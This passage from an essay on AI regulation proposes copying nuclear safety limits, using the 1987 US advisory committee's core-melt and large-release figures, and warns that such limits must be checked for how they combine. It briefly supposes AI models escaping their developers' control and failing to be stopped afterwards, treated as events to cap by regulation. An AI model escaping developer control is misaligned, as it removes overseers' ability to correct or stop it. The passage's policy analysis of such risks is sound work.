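AI regulators could also borrow an idea from nuclear regulators and limit the events that come before a disaster. In 1987 the American advisory committee proposed keeping the chance of a core melt below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance that a melt would lead to a large release below 1 in 10. An AI regulator could set similar limits on models escaping their developers' control, which it might be able to count, and on failures to stop them afterwards. It would have to check how the limits combine. The committee's two figures multiply to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, ten times its own limit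 for a large release, so a plant could meet both and still exceed that limit.
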